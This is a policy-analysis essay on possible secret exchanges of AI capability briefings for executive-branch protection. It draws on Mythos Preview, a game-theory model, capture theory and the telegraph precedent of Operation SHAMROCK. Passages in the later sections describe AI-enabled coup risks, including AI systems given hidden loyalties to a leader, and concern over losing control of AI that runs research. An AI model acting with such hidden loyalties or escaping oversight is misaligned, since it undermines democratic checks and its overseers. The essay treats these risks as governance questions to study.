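# Secret Briefings in Exchange for Protection: Bargains Between Frontier AI Developers and the US Executive Branch

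## What a developer and the executive branch could exchange

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies know what their newest models can do months before most outsiders, and they depend on the federal government as a customer and regulator. A developer could therefore give security agencies early or exclusive knowledge in exchange for protection from the executive branch, such as defense contracts, gentle enforcement, or help against state laws. Such a trade is a security patronage bargain, even if neither side ever states it. Nobody has documented an explicit one between an AI company and the US government.

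Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has not released is speeding up the company's AI research. It briefs only the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks. A few months later, the Pentagon renews the company's contract, the Commerce Department approves its exports, and the White House presses Congress to override a state law that would have made the company report more. Each act could have an innocent explanation, but members of Congress cannot check it because they do not know that the briefing took place.

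### Internal acceleration

The discovery in that example is internal acceleration, which is a developer's use of its own unreleased AI to speed up its AI research. It can compound, since faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the scale. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the humans' total working time.

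More agents at work need not mean proportionally faster progress. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and on average they felt about four times as productive as they would be without AI (*System Card*, 2026). The company nonetheless estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Researchers have to test promising ideas in large experiments, and being more productive doesn't give them the computing power those experiments need. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

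In the autumn METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of overall progress as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the share prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

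A security agency would want to know early that a company's research has sped up, so that it can plan for the consequences, help guard the models against theft, and ask to use them. Anthropic's system card lists weapons development, energy and AI among the fields in which automated research could upset the global balance of power.

Developers have already shared the headline fact outside the executive branch, so the supposition that the developer "briefs nobody else" does not fit the record on that point. OpenAI published its figures and argued that the law should require companies to track such progress in public. Anthropic told prospective shareholders. The companies have held back the details. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground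 that it could help rival developers. Brinsa's commentary on METR's findings, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

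The gap is numerically tiny, but it is all that matters to a legislator who wants to know whether a threshold has been passed. Exclusive knowledge in this field would probably take this form, with a public summary and decisive evidence that fewer people can see. Nothing in METR's account suggests that a security agency saw that evidence.

The law requires developers to disclose little about how they use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties apply when a company releases a model, and that outsiders cannot see internal use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note two exceptions. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers to report how they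 use their models to build others. But neither text specifies which facts about internal use a developer must report, so a developer could comply and still leave out the revealing ones.

### Mythos Preview and the models behind it

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a developer holding a model back and talking to the government about it first. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's systems. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of these skills.

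The public announcement came six weeks later, on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

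An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The discussions included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gives the same company account and adds that Anthropic was then in court against the government over a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that shuts a supplier out of defense work.

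Intelligence agencies have a particular stake in such a briefing because they collect software flaws to break into foreign networks, and a flaw loses most of its value once someone fixes it. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that a weakness found in an adversary's network may well exist in American infrastructure too, so officials must weigh exploiting it against fixing it. An agency that learns of a flaw first can take part in that decision.

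Anthropic disclosed these talks in its April 7 announcement, which mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. Within days, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was commenting on the model. The officials learned about the model early, but any exclusive knowledge they had did not stay exclusive for long.

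Later models may leave more room for exclusivity. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic explained that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubted that anyone could release these models safely, and some people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a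 model internal does not make it safe. Mills's sources are anonymous, but neither company's reply, as quoted, disputes that the stronger models exist. If companies keep their best models internal, officials will learn what those models can do mainly from the companies or from people the companies give access.

### Who holds what

A developer has three assets to offer: knowledge of what its models can do, early access to them, and technical staff of a kind that agencies struggle to keep. The first two lose value if a rival catches up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities by the time Axios published *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, about a month after the Mythos announcement. A developer that wanted lasting protection would therefore have to keep supplying new information.

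The executive's assets lie in several offices.

| Office | What it controls |
|---|---|
| White House | Executive orders, classification policy, the president's program in Congress; its National Economic Council works on AI legislation and its National Cyber Director on model security |
| Pentagon (also "Department of War") | Defense contracts and supply-chain risk designations |
| National Security Agency, within the Pentagon | Classified tests of models' hacking ability |
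| Commerce Department | Export licenses; model testing through CAISI |
| Treasury Department | Dealings with banks over AI risk; the chair of the committee that reviews foreign investment |
| Justice Department | Antitrust cases, criminal prosecution, lawsuits against states |

Several of these offices take part in the confidential review of unreleased models that President Trump set up by order in June 2026. Under that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

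The offices of the executive branch do not act as one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross clashing over who should handle advanced AI, and influence shifting as advisers left. A favor from one office would not bind another. Anthropic's early briefings in April did not stop Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from imposing export controls on the company in June.

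The executive's powers also differ in how far it can use them without Congress. It can award defense contracts almost entirely on its own. Congress approves the money and sets rules for competition, but those rules have national security exceptions, and the Defense Department chooses the supplier.

**Export controls** are federal rules that require a company to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Congress delegated this power long ago, so the Commerce Department can grant or refuse a license, or rewrite the rules, without a new vote.

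**Antitrust enforcement** means using competition law against mergers and monopolies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission share this job, and either can decline to bring a case. This is a convenient favor because an investigation that never opens leaves little trace. But it offers only partial protection, since state attorneys general and injured competitors can sue on their own.

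**Preemption**, the overriding of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. A president can lobby for it and can send the Justice Department to challenge a state's law in court, but cannot cancel the law by decree. According to Axios, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council worked with two departing advisers to push for preemption. The White House can promise little more than that kind of effort. If a bargain included preemption, the developer's reward would therefore need the votes of the same legislators from whom the briefings were kept secret.

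The executive branch can also **classify** information, which means marking it as secret on national security grounds. Passing classified information to people without clearance is an offense. The executive alone decides what to classify, but it can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer's own finding does not become classified merely because the company told the NSA about it, and the company remains free to tell Congress as well. The NSA's tests of the same model can be classified, because the government produces them. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the criteria for the confidential review are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them and the public gets no chance to comment.

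### Telling a bargain from its neighbors

A security patronage bargain resembles bribery, lobbying and procurement but differs from each. Bribery requires that someone corruptly offer or give a thing of value, typically money or a job, to influence an official's act. A briefing to an agency need not enrich any official, so a patronage bargain could exist without anyone committing bribery. Lobbying is closer to such a bargain, because a lobbyist also brings officials information and wants something from them. But a lobbyist uses the information to persuade officials, while a developer in a patronage bargain trades it for protection. In ordinary procurement, an agency pays a stated price for a stated product and does not offer protection from regulators as part of the deal.

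Legitimate partnership is the hardest case to distinguish, because it also involves confidential talks. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels, so secrecy toward the public is poor evidence of anything improper. Other motives fall between the legitimate and the improper. While the June order was being drafted, Axios reported, citing sources at the leading companies, that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps." This could be a tacit exchange, in which each side keeps giving because it expects the other to do so, or it could equally be what most industries do when they expect regulation.

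Four tests help to sort the cases, and Mythos Preview shows how each works.

The first is timing, or whether the protection follows the disclosure. Within about a month of the April announcement, Axios reported, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and take on Anthropic's new models. But timing is weak evidence, because AI policy moved so fast in 2026 that almost any favorable decision came soon after some briefing.

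Conditionality is a stricter test, met only if the protection would end if the access stopped. It distinguishes a bargain from a coincidence, but it is hard to observe because it usually shows only when the relationship breaks down. No report on the guidance ties it to continued briefings, and agencies may simply have wanted to use the model.

The next question is whether the office departed from normal treatment. Its treatment of the developer can be compared with its treatment of a similar company that gave no special access, or with its own earlier practice. The first comparison is often impossible because there are so few frontier developers. Under the second, giving a developer a way around a blacklisting looks more like a return to normal than a favor.

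The last test is concealment from legislators, which the Mythos briefings do not meet because the company announced them. This test covers only what the parties kept from members of Congress, not everything they kept from the public. Concealment can also be partial. The law requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and a closed briefing to those committees could meet that requirement while the members who draft AI legislation learned nothing.

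## Theory: when an exchange of secrets for protection would last

No court would enforce a security patronage bargain. If a developer briefed an agency for a year and never received the favor it expected, the developer could not sue, and complaining publicly would reveal its own part in the deal. The bargain therefore lasts only while both sides would rather continue it than cheat. Economists study such bargains as repeated games, in which the same players keep facing the same choice and can respond to what the other did last time.

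### A model of the exchange

In each period, say a quarter, the developer gives the executive branch access to what it knows and receives protection worth *b*. The developer's loss from giving access, *c*, includes staff time, the risk that a competitor learns something, and the chance that officials react to the news by regulating. The executive receives access worth *a* and loses *k* by providing protection, mostly in political capital and the resentment of other companies. Both sides gain if *b* exceeds *c* and *a* exceeds *k*, whether the exchange is explicit or tacit.

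The developer can also cheat by accepting this quarter's protection and withholding its findings, and the agency can cheat by accepting the briefing and doing nothing for the company. If the other side then stops cooperating for good, the cheater gets the full b (or a) once and nothing afterwards.

Whether that is tempting depends on how much a player values future gains. The discount factor δ (delta) measures this. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next quarter is worth 9 today. There is also a probability *p* in each period that the arrangement is exposed and ends. A player therefore multiplies next period's gains by δ(1−p) to account for both the delay and the risk of exposure.

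A developer that keeps cooperating earns b − c now, δ(1−p) times as much next period, and so on. The series adds up to (b − c) / (1 − δ(1−p)). Cheating earns b. Cooperation is at least as good when

(b − c) / (1 − δ(1−p)) ≥ b, which simplifies to **δ(1−p) ≥ c/b**.

The same steps for the executive give **δ(1−p) ≥ k/a**.

Each side keeps to the exchange only if it puts enough weight on the future, relative to the ratio of what it gives to what it gets. This must hold for both sides, so the side that gives more relative to what it gets determines whether the exchange lasts.

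As an invented example, let b = 10, c = 6, a = 5, k = 4 and δ = 0.9. The developer's ratio is then 0.6 and the executive's is 0.8.

| Chance of exposure (p) | δ(1−p) | Developer: continue / cheat | Executive: continue / cheat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 5 | Lasts |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 21.1 / 10 | 5.3 / 5 | Barely lasts |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 14.3 / 10 | 3.6 / 5 | Executive cheats |
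| 0.4 | 0.54 | 8.7 / 10 | 2.2 / 5 | Both cheat |

At p = 0.2 the developer would keep to the bargain, but the executive would break it, because it gains only 1 per period and could take 5 at once. The executive would defect once the risk of discovery passed about 11 percent per period, compared with 33 percent for the developer. Journalists and investigators could therefore end such an arrangement without making discovery likely. They would only have to raise the perceived risk above the lower threshold, which with other numbers could be the developer's.

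In this version, exposure only ends the exchange. In practice, it can also be expensive. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on technology companies and government surveillance, cites predictions that American firms would lose between $35 billion and $180 billion after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA. If exposure also imposes a penalty L on the executive, the executive's condition becomes δ(1−p) ≥ k/(a − pL). With L = 10 and a 5 percent risk of exposure, the left side is 0.855 and the right side is 0.889, so the exchange fails. Without the penalty, it would easily survive the same risk.

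A shared secret can also deter cheating, because each party could expose the other. At p = 0.2 the executive gains 1.4 by cheating, so it would keep the bargain if it expected to lose more than that from a retaliatory leak. But the leaker would have to reveal its own role too, which makes the threat less believable.

### Elections, rivals and unequal power

The model has no final period, but presidents leave office on a known date. In the last quarter before that date, neither side has a reason to give anything, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to give in the quarter before either, and so on back to the first quarter. Real exchanges need not collapse this way, because the NSA's career staff outlast presidents, a successor may honor an understanding, and an official may hope for a job at the company later.

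Treating turnover as one more way for the exchange to end is probably more realistic. Suppose each quarter brings a 10 percent chance that the key officials leave and their replacements refuse to continue the exchange. The weight of the future then drops from 0.9 to 0.81 even with no risk of exposure, and adding a 2 percent risk of exposure is enough to give the executive reason to break the bargain. Influence over AI policy in the White House shifted as advisers left in 2026, so turnover on this scale is plausible.

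Rival developers weaken the exchange further, because access is valuable only while the executive cannot get the same thing elsewhere. If competition lowers a from 5 to 4.4, the executive's ratio rises to 0.91, and the executive drops out even with no risk of exposure. Leads in AI shrink quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Secret software flaws lose value in a similar way. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that as AI makes flaws cheaper to find, more people will find the same ones independently. Internal acceleration may be the exception, because a company whose research keeps speeding up has something new to report every quarter.

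Rivals also give the executive alternative partners. If it could cheat one developer and then start an arrangement with another, worth 6 to it in total from the next period on, cheating would bring 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, slightly more than the 10 it gets from loyalty. The second developer may never hear of the first one's experience, so fear of a bad reputation may not deter the executive from cheating as it would in an open market. The secrecy that protects the exchange from Congress therefore also makes the executive's promises less trustworthy.

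Unequal power has the opposite effect. The government can blacklist, investigate or prosecute a company, and no company can do the same to the government. A favor such as lobbying for a bill takes effort from the executive, but refraining from a punishment may take almost none. If k is 1 instead of 4, the executive's ratio falls to 0.2, and the developer now has reason to quit first, at a 33 percent risk of exposure. In this example, then, an arrangement that rests on threats survives three times as much risk as one that rests on favors. It would also be closer to extortion, with the developer as much a victim as a partner.

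The shakiest assumption may be that each side can see whether the other has delivered. An agency cannot easily tell whether a briefing left out the most important finding, and a developer cannot tell how hard the White House pressed Congress for preemption. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a similar problem in cartels whose members cannot observe one another's output. To deter cheating, members must punish bad results even when bad luck caused them, so cooperation sometimes collapses although nobody cheated. A public falling-out between a developer and the executive would therefore not prove that either had broken a promise.

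### Regulatory capture

In the model, k is the cost to the officials who grant the protection. Most of the harm may fall on other people, such as residents of a state whose safety law no longer applies or competitors who lose a contract. k is then smaller than the total harm, and the exchange is easier to sustain than if officials bore all of it.

Theories of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, begin from this imbalance. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because the state can subsidize them, keep out newcomers and hamper substitutes. In return, they give politicians votes and resources. A handful of companies with a great deal to gain will organize to get what they want, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Frontier developers fit this description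 because they are few and have enormous sums at stake. But Stigler was explaining benefits for an industry as a whole. A patronage bargain could favor one developer over the others, and the developer would offer information rather than votes or money.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models how information affects dealings among Congress, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows how efficient it is but Congress doesn't, so an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one and collect payments for costs it doesn't have. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the firm's true efficiency, which it can give to Congress or hide, but cannot forge. An efficient firm would give up any amount less than its extra profit to have the proof hidden.

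Congress has two defenses in this model. It can give the agency a reward for reporting the hidden fact that is worth at least as much to the agency as the firm's favor. If concealment is worth 10 to the firm, and the agency gets half the value of whatever the firm spends on favors, the reward must be at least 5. Or Congress can write rules that depend less on the hidden fact, so that the firm gains less by hiding it. Laffont and Tirole showed that such rules also weaken firms' incentives to cut costs.

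For AI, the hidden fact might be that a model has crossed a danger threshold that should trigger new duties. A law that based duties on something visible, such as a company's spending on computing power, would leave less to conceal, but it would also burden some companies whose models are harmless.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides information only if the firm gives it something in return. A security agency might keep quiet without any favor, because it wants the information for its own work and fears that a developer will stop talking if its findings reach Congress. Concealment could therefore be more likely than in their model. The model also assumes that the firm and the agency will honor a side deal, while the repeated game shows when they would.

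### Why secrecy silences the alarm

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways for legislators to watch agencies. With "police patrols," Congress directly inspects a sample of an agency's work through hearings, documents and visits. With "fire alarms," Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agency decisions and complain, and then responds to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, while responding to a complaint can earn the gratitude of an aggrieved constituent.

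Companies can sound such an alarm about security matters. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, recounts that Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns because a Microsoft representative had talked about them at a conference in Aspen.

A fire alarm needs somebody who knows what happened and wants to complain. In a patronage bargain, the developer and the agency know, but both gain from silence. The people who lose out don't know they have anything to complain about. A rival might suspect a bargain from a run of favorable decisions, but it could not prove much. That leaves employees, who could lose their jobs or, if they reveal classified material, face prosecution. Fire alarms are a large part of p in the model, so secrecy lowers p toward the range where the exchange lasts.

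Patrols could make up for this if legislators or other overseers carried them out, but evidence from a related field is discouraging. interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* surveyed intelligence overseers from eleven democracies about contracts with companies that sell data. All but one delegation said that nobody informs them when an agency signs a new contract, and none could block one. The survey covered data purchases rather than AI briefings, but a briefing leaves even less of a record than a contract.

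Guariglia adds that two kinds of secrecy reinforce each other when the government relies on private AI. He warned the subcommittee that drawing on companies' expertise for national security may mean "merging proprietary and government secrecy." Overclassification and overly broad protection for vendors' commercial information then both obstruct congressional oversight. The company can tell a legislator that the answer is a trade secret, and the agency can say that it is classified. A legislator who defeats the trade-secret claim must still contest the classification, because different people make the two decisions under different rules.

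A developer may still legally take its own findings to Congress. A committee can also subpoena a company, and trade secrecy alone does not excuse the company from answering, but the committee has to know what to ask for. The developer has commercial reasons to stay quiet, and the agency can legally withhold the account it owes the public. The argument predates frontier AI. In *The Public Private "Handshake" and the National Surveillance State*, Balkin (2006) wanted the public or an independent agency to scrutinize classified contracts between the government and data companies.

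### Companies as partners and as watchdogs

Legal scholars disagree about whether a company in this position would ever speak up. Jon Michaels took the more pessimistic view in *All the President's Spies* (2008), a study of informal intelligence partnerships after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He described "handshake" arrangements in which companies gave agencies information without a formal legal demand. According to the summary of this argument in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, officials can win companies over by appealing to their patriotism and their wish to stay on good terms with regulators. One telephone company alleged that it lost government contracts after refusing to help the NSA. If that is true, the government made contracts conditional on cooperation.

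That wish to please regulators is close to a tacit exchange, but it is not the only reason agencies work with companies. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism*, a thesis chapter from Aberystwyth University, also stresses both a long political movement toward privatization and a shortage of staff. One official said that some agencies had lost as much as 40 percent of their capability in the 1990s. According to the chapter, officials sometimes used contractors to escape oversight, but this does not fully explain how far the partnerships grew. Agencies that lack AI specialists today have the same innocent reason to seek out developers.

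Alan Rozenshtein is more hopeful about companies. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), he argues that firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook restrain government surveillance because agencies depend on them. The firms can insist on full legal process, go to court, rally public opinion and legislators, and design products that make surveillance harder, as Apple did with encryption. Congress and the courts can supervise only the programs they know about, and each of these tactics brings surveillance to their attention.

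Deeks extends the argument from surveillance to secret operations more broadly. She calls technology companies "secrecy surrogates" because they see things the public cannot and have their own reasons to challenge the executive. A security company that acts on faulty intelligence will fail its customers, so it wants the intelligence to be accurate. A company that helps with something illegal has to consider that its role could leak. Companies also have leverage because they can withhold their own information about threats.

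She acknowledges that this check has weaknesses. A cooperative company may get early warnings that an uncooperative one does not. Some company executives used to work for the agencies they would have to question. Companies with government contracts may "pull their punches" to keep them. The check also lasts only as long as the executive branch needs the companies' help.

Neither argument for optimism applies well to a patronage bargain. Much of the financial incentive that Rozenshtein describes comes from customers, who have reason to punish a company that hands their messages to an agency. A developer that briefs the NSA on its own research gives away nobody's messages, so few customers would mind. Deeks is mostly concerned with companies that question the government's secrets, but in a patronage bargain the secret starts with the company, which would have to report on itself.

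The companies' leverage does carry over. Anthropic was briefing officials about Mythos Preview while fighting the government in court, so a developer that briefs officials may still oppose them. Companies also respond differently to government demands. *Cooperation or Resistance?* points out that Google fought a 2006 government demand for users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. If officials offered the same quiet deal to several developers, a single refusal could expose it, so a bargain with one developer is safer for officials.

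Michaels also saw a role for companies in oversight. He proposed making them assess the legality of government requests themselves and disclose their information-sharing agreements. Rozenshtein warned against relying on companies to repair democratic deficits, because their views on surveillance can be idiosyncratic and the market does not reliably push them toward what the public wants. The two are closer than their reputations suggest, since both think companies can be useful to oversight and neither would rely on the companies' goodwill.

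### The case for an open exchange

Trading information for government help is not wrong in itself, and there is a serious case for doing more of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make that case in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Competition gives developers good reasons to say little about these systems. But to prepare for cyberattacks, or for a company losing control of an AI that runs its research, the government needs to know what the systems can do.

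Stix and colleagues propose a trade in which transparency about internal systems "could be exchanged for access to energy resources and enhanced security from the government." A developer would document a system's abilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally, and share this document with selected people, including the relevant agencies. It would set up one body to oversee decisions about internal use and a technical team to monitor the systems day to day. It would also limit which employees can use the strongest systems, and plan with the government for emergencies. The proposal draws on how other industries handle biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where targeted disclosure of safety information is common.

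Both sides would get something they badly want. Data centers need huge amounts of electricity, and a private company would struggle on its own to defend its models against a foreign intelligence service. The public would also benefit, since a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with the company. The main difference from a patronage bargain is that electricity and guards do not excuse a developer from any rule. Openness alone does not guarantee this, because a developer can publicly propose to trade access for relief from state laws, as OpenAI did in 2025.

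The repeated game also supports openness. If the parties publish the terms, exposure can no longer end the exchange, so p drops to zero. With the invented numbers, the exchange then lasts comfortably, at 0.9 against the 0.8 that the executive needs. Parties who choose secrecy give up that stability, so they presumably have a reason. The finding may be dangerous in the wrong hands, which justifies hiding it, but it is much harder to see how that danger justifies hiding what the company received. The parties most likely hide that because legislators or voters would object.

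Even the fact of a briefing may be sensitive, because competitors can infer from a sudden meeting at the NSA that something has happened. Regular meetings on a published schedule would largely solve this problem.

The proposal has weaknesses. Rewarding disclosure makes it look optional, and a developer might withhold information to get better terms. Stix and colleagues also list cleared company staff and relevant government agencies as recipients, but not legislators. An administration that followed their summary exactly could therefore learn things that Congress does not know. To be open in the sense that matters here, an exchange would have to publish its terms and share the substance of the disclosures with a congressional committee.

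An executive might resist constraining itself in this way, though there are precedents. Michaels (2011) studied a reorganization that left the executive with legal, political and organizational constraints on two critical functions. It would not otherwise have faced them.

### Concentration of power

The worst outcome discussed so far is bad policy that nobody corrects, but some researchers worry about something much larger. Stix and colleagues warn that if AI research accelerates inside a company, power could build up there undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

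Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the premise that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. They identify three sources of danger. AI systems in the army or the civil service could be loyal to a leader rather than to the law. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear neutral. And a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, weapons design and hacking, especially if automated research had put one project far ahead of all others.

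A patronage bargain most directly affects exclusive access. Davidson and his coauthors want several independent bodies to know what the strongest AI systems can do and to be able to use them, so that each body can check the others. A developer that briefs only one agency works against this. The few officials who know about the system may also be the ones with the most to gain from it.

A sufficiently powerful model would also undermine the repeated game, in which each side keeps to the bargain because it expects to need the other later. An executive that had its own copy of such a model would no longer need the developer, and a developer that had one might no longer need protection. Once either side stops needing the other, the prospect of future cooperation no longer restrains it. Exposure of the exchange could therefore matter least to the stronger side at the time when outsiders would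 most want it.

This argument calls for caution. A briefing gives an agency knowledge of a system but not control over it. While several American developers remain close to one another in capability, no single one could easily give an agency a decisive lead. Wider sharing also has dangers, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a disaster could happen, and its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves and who controls it. Their argument still gives legislators a reason to care about exclusive knowledge, even when every favor the developer receives is trivial.

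### Exchange or coincidence

Meeting the two conditions makes a bargain possible but does not make it likely. For any values of a, b, c and k at which giving has a real downside, there is another stable outcome in which neither side gives anything, because neither has a reason to start if it expects nothing from the other. We cannot tell from the algebra which of the two outcomes a given developer and agency have settled into.

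The quantities are also impossible to measure with any confidence, including what a briefing is worth to the NSA and the odds that a secret arrangement will leak. Small changes in the assumed numbers can make the same bargain look permanent or doomed. The model is more useful for comparing bargains. Other things equal, an exchange should last longer when the protection is easy to give, the officials stay in their jobs, the developer keeps its lead and few people know about the arrangement.

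A deeper difficulty is that each side might help the other without getting anything in return. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must strip away safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks the belief is false and persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. An official who sincerely holds this belief would shield developers from regulation for nothing in return because he thinks it is good policy, so his k in the model is negative. A developer may likewise brief an agency because it wants help against hackers, in which case its c is negative too.

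From outside, a company and an official who sincerely opposes regulation would look exactly like partners in a bargain, with information flowing one way and protection the other, year after year. The only difference is that protection in a bargain depends on the briefings, while the sincere official would go on opposing regulation after they ended. Evidence of a bargain therefore has to come from cases where a company withdrew its cooperation or an administration withdrew its protection, and there is a record of what the other side did next.

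## Historical cases: telegraph and telephone companies

A few American telegraph and telephone companies have refused to cooperate with security agencies. Western Union International stopped giving telegrams to the NSA in 1972, and Qwest's former chief executive said that the Denver telephone company refused an NSA request in 2001. Like frontier AI developers, telegraph and telephone companies were a handful of private firms with something security agencies badly wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.

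### Operation SHAMROCK

For almost thirty years, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most telegrams leaving the country, in an operation code-named SHAMROCK. Toward the end, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Most of what outsiders know about the operation comes from the Church Committee, the Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

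During the Second World War, military censors could read all international messages. The Army wanted to keep its access to foreign governments' traffic when the war ended, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York. An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the scheme illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president gave in on condition that the Attorney General approved, and RCA's president agreed on the same condition.

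The companies' own lawyers all advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a message to divulge it. The executives were apparently willing to ignore that advice if the Attorney General would protect them. The committee found no proof that he promised this protection in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by October.

Two years later the companies wanted firmer guarantees, from the President as well as his cabinet. On December 16, 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA. He told them, speaking for President Truman, that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution in federal court. According to the Church Committee's first public account of the meeting (1975), he also promised no public exposure. Forrestal warned the companies that he could not bind his successors,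 so in 1949 they went to the next secretary, Louis Johnson. He told them that Truman and the Attorney General had approved. The committee found no sign that anyone renewed the promise after that.

This is the most explicit exchange of access for protection in this history, but the protection covered only the legal risk that the help itself created. The companies and the NSA both denied that the government ever paid or favored the companies in return, and the companies said they had acted out of patriotism. Senator Gary Hart worried that a company might one day threaten to quit unless the government granted it a benefit or halted an investigation, although he said the committee had found no case of this. An AI developer that briefs the NSA about its own model breaks no law, so it needs no immunity for the briefing. Any protection it received would have to concern some other matter, and the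 telegraph companies apparently never traded their help for that kind of protection.

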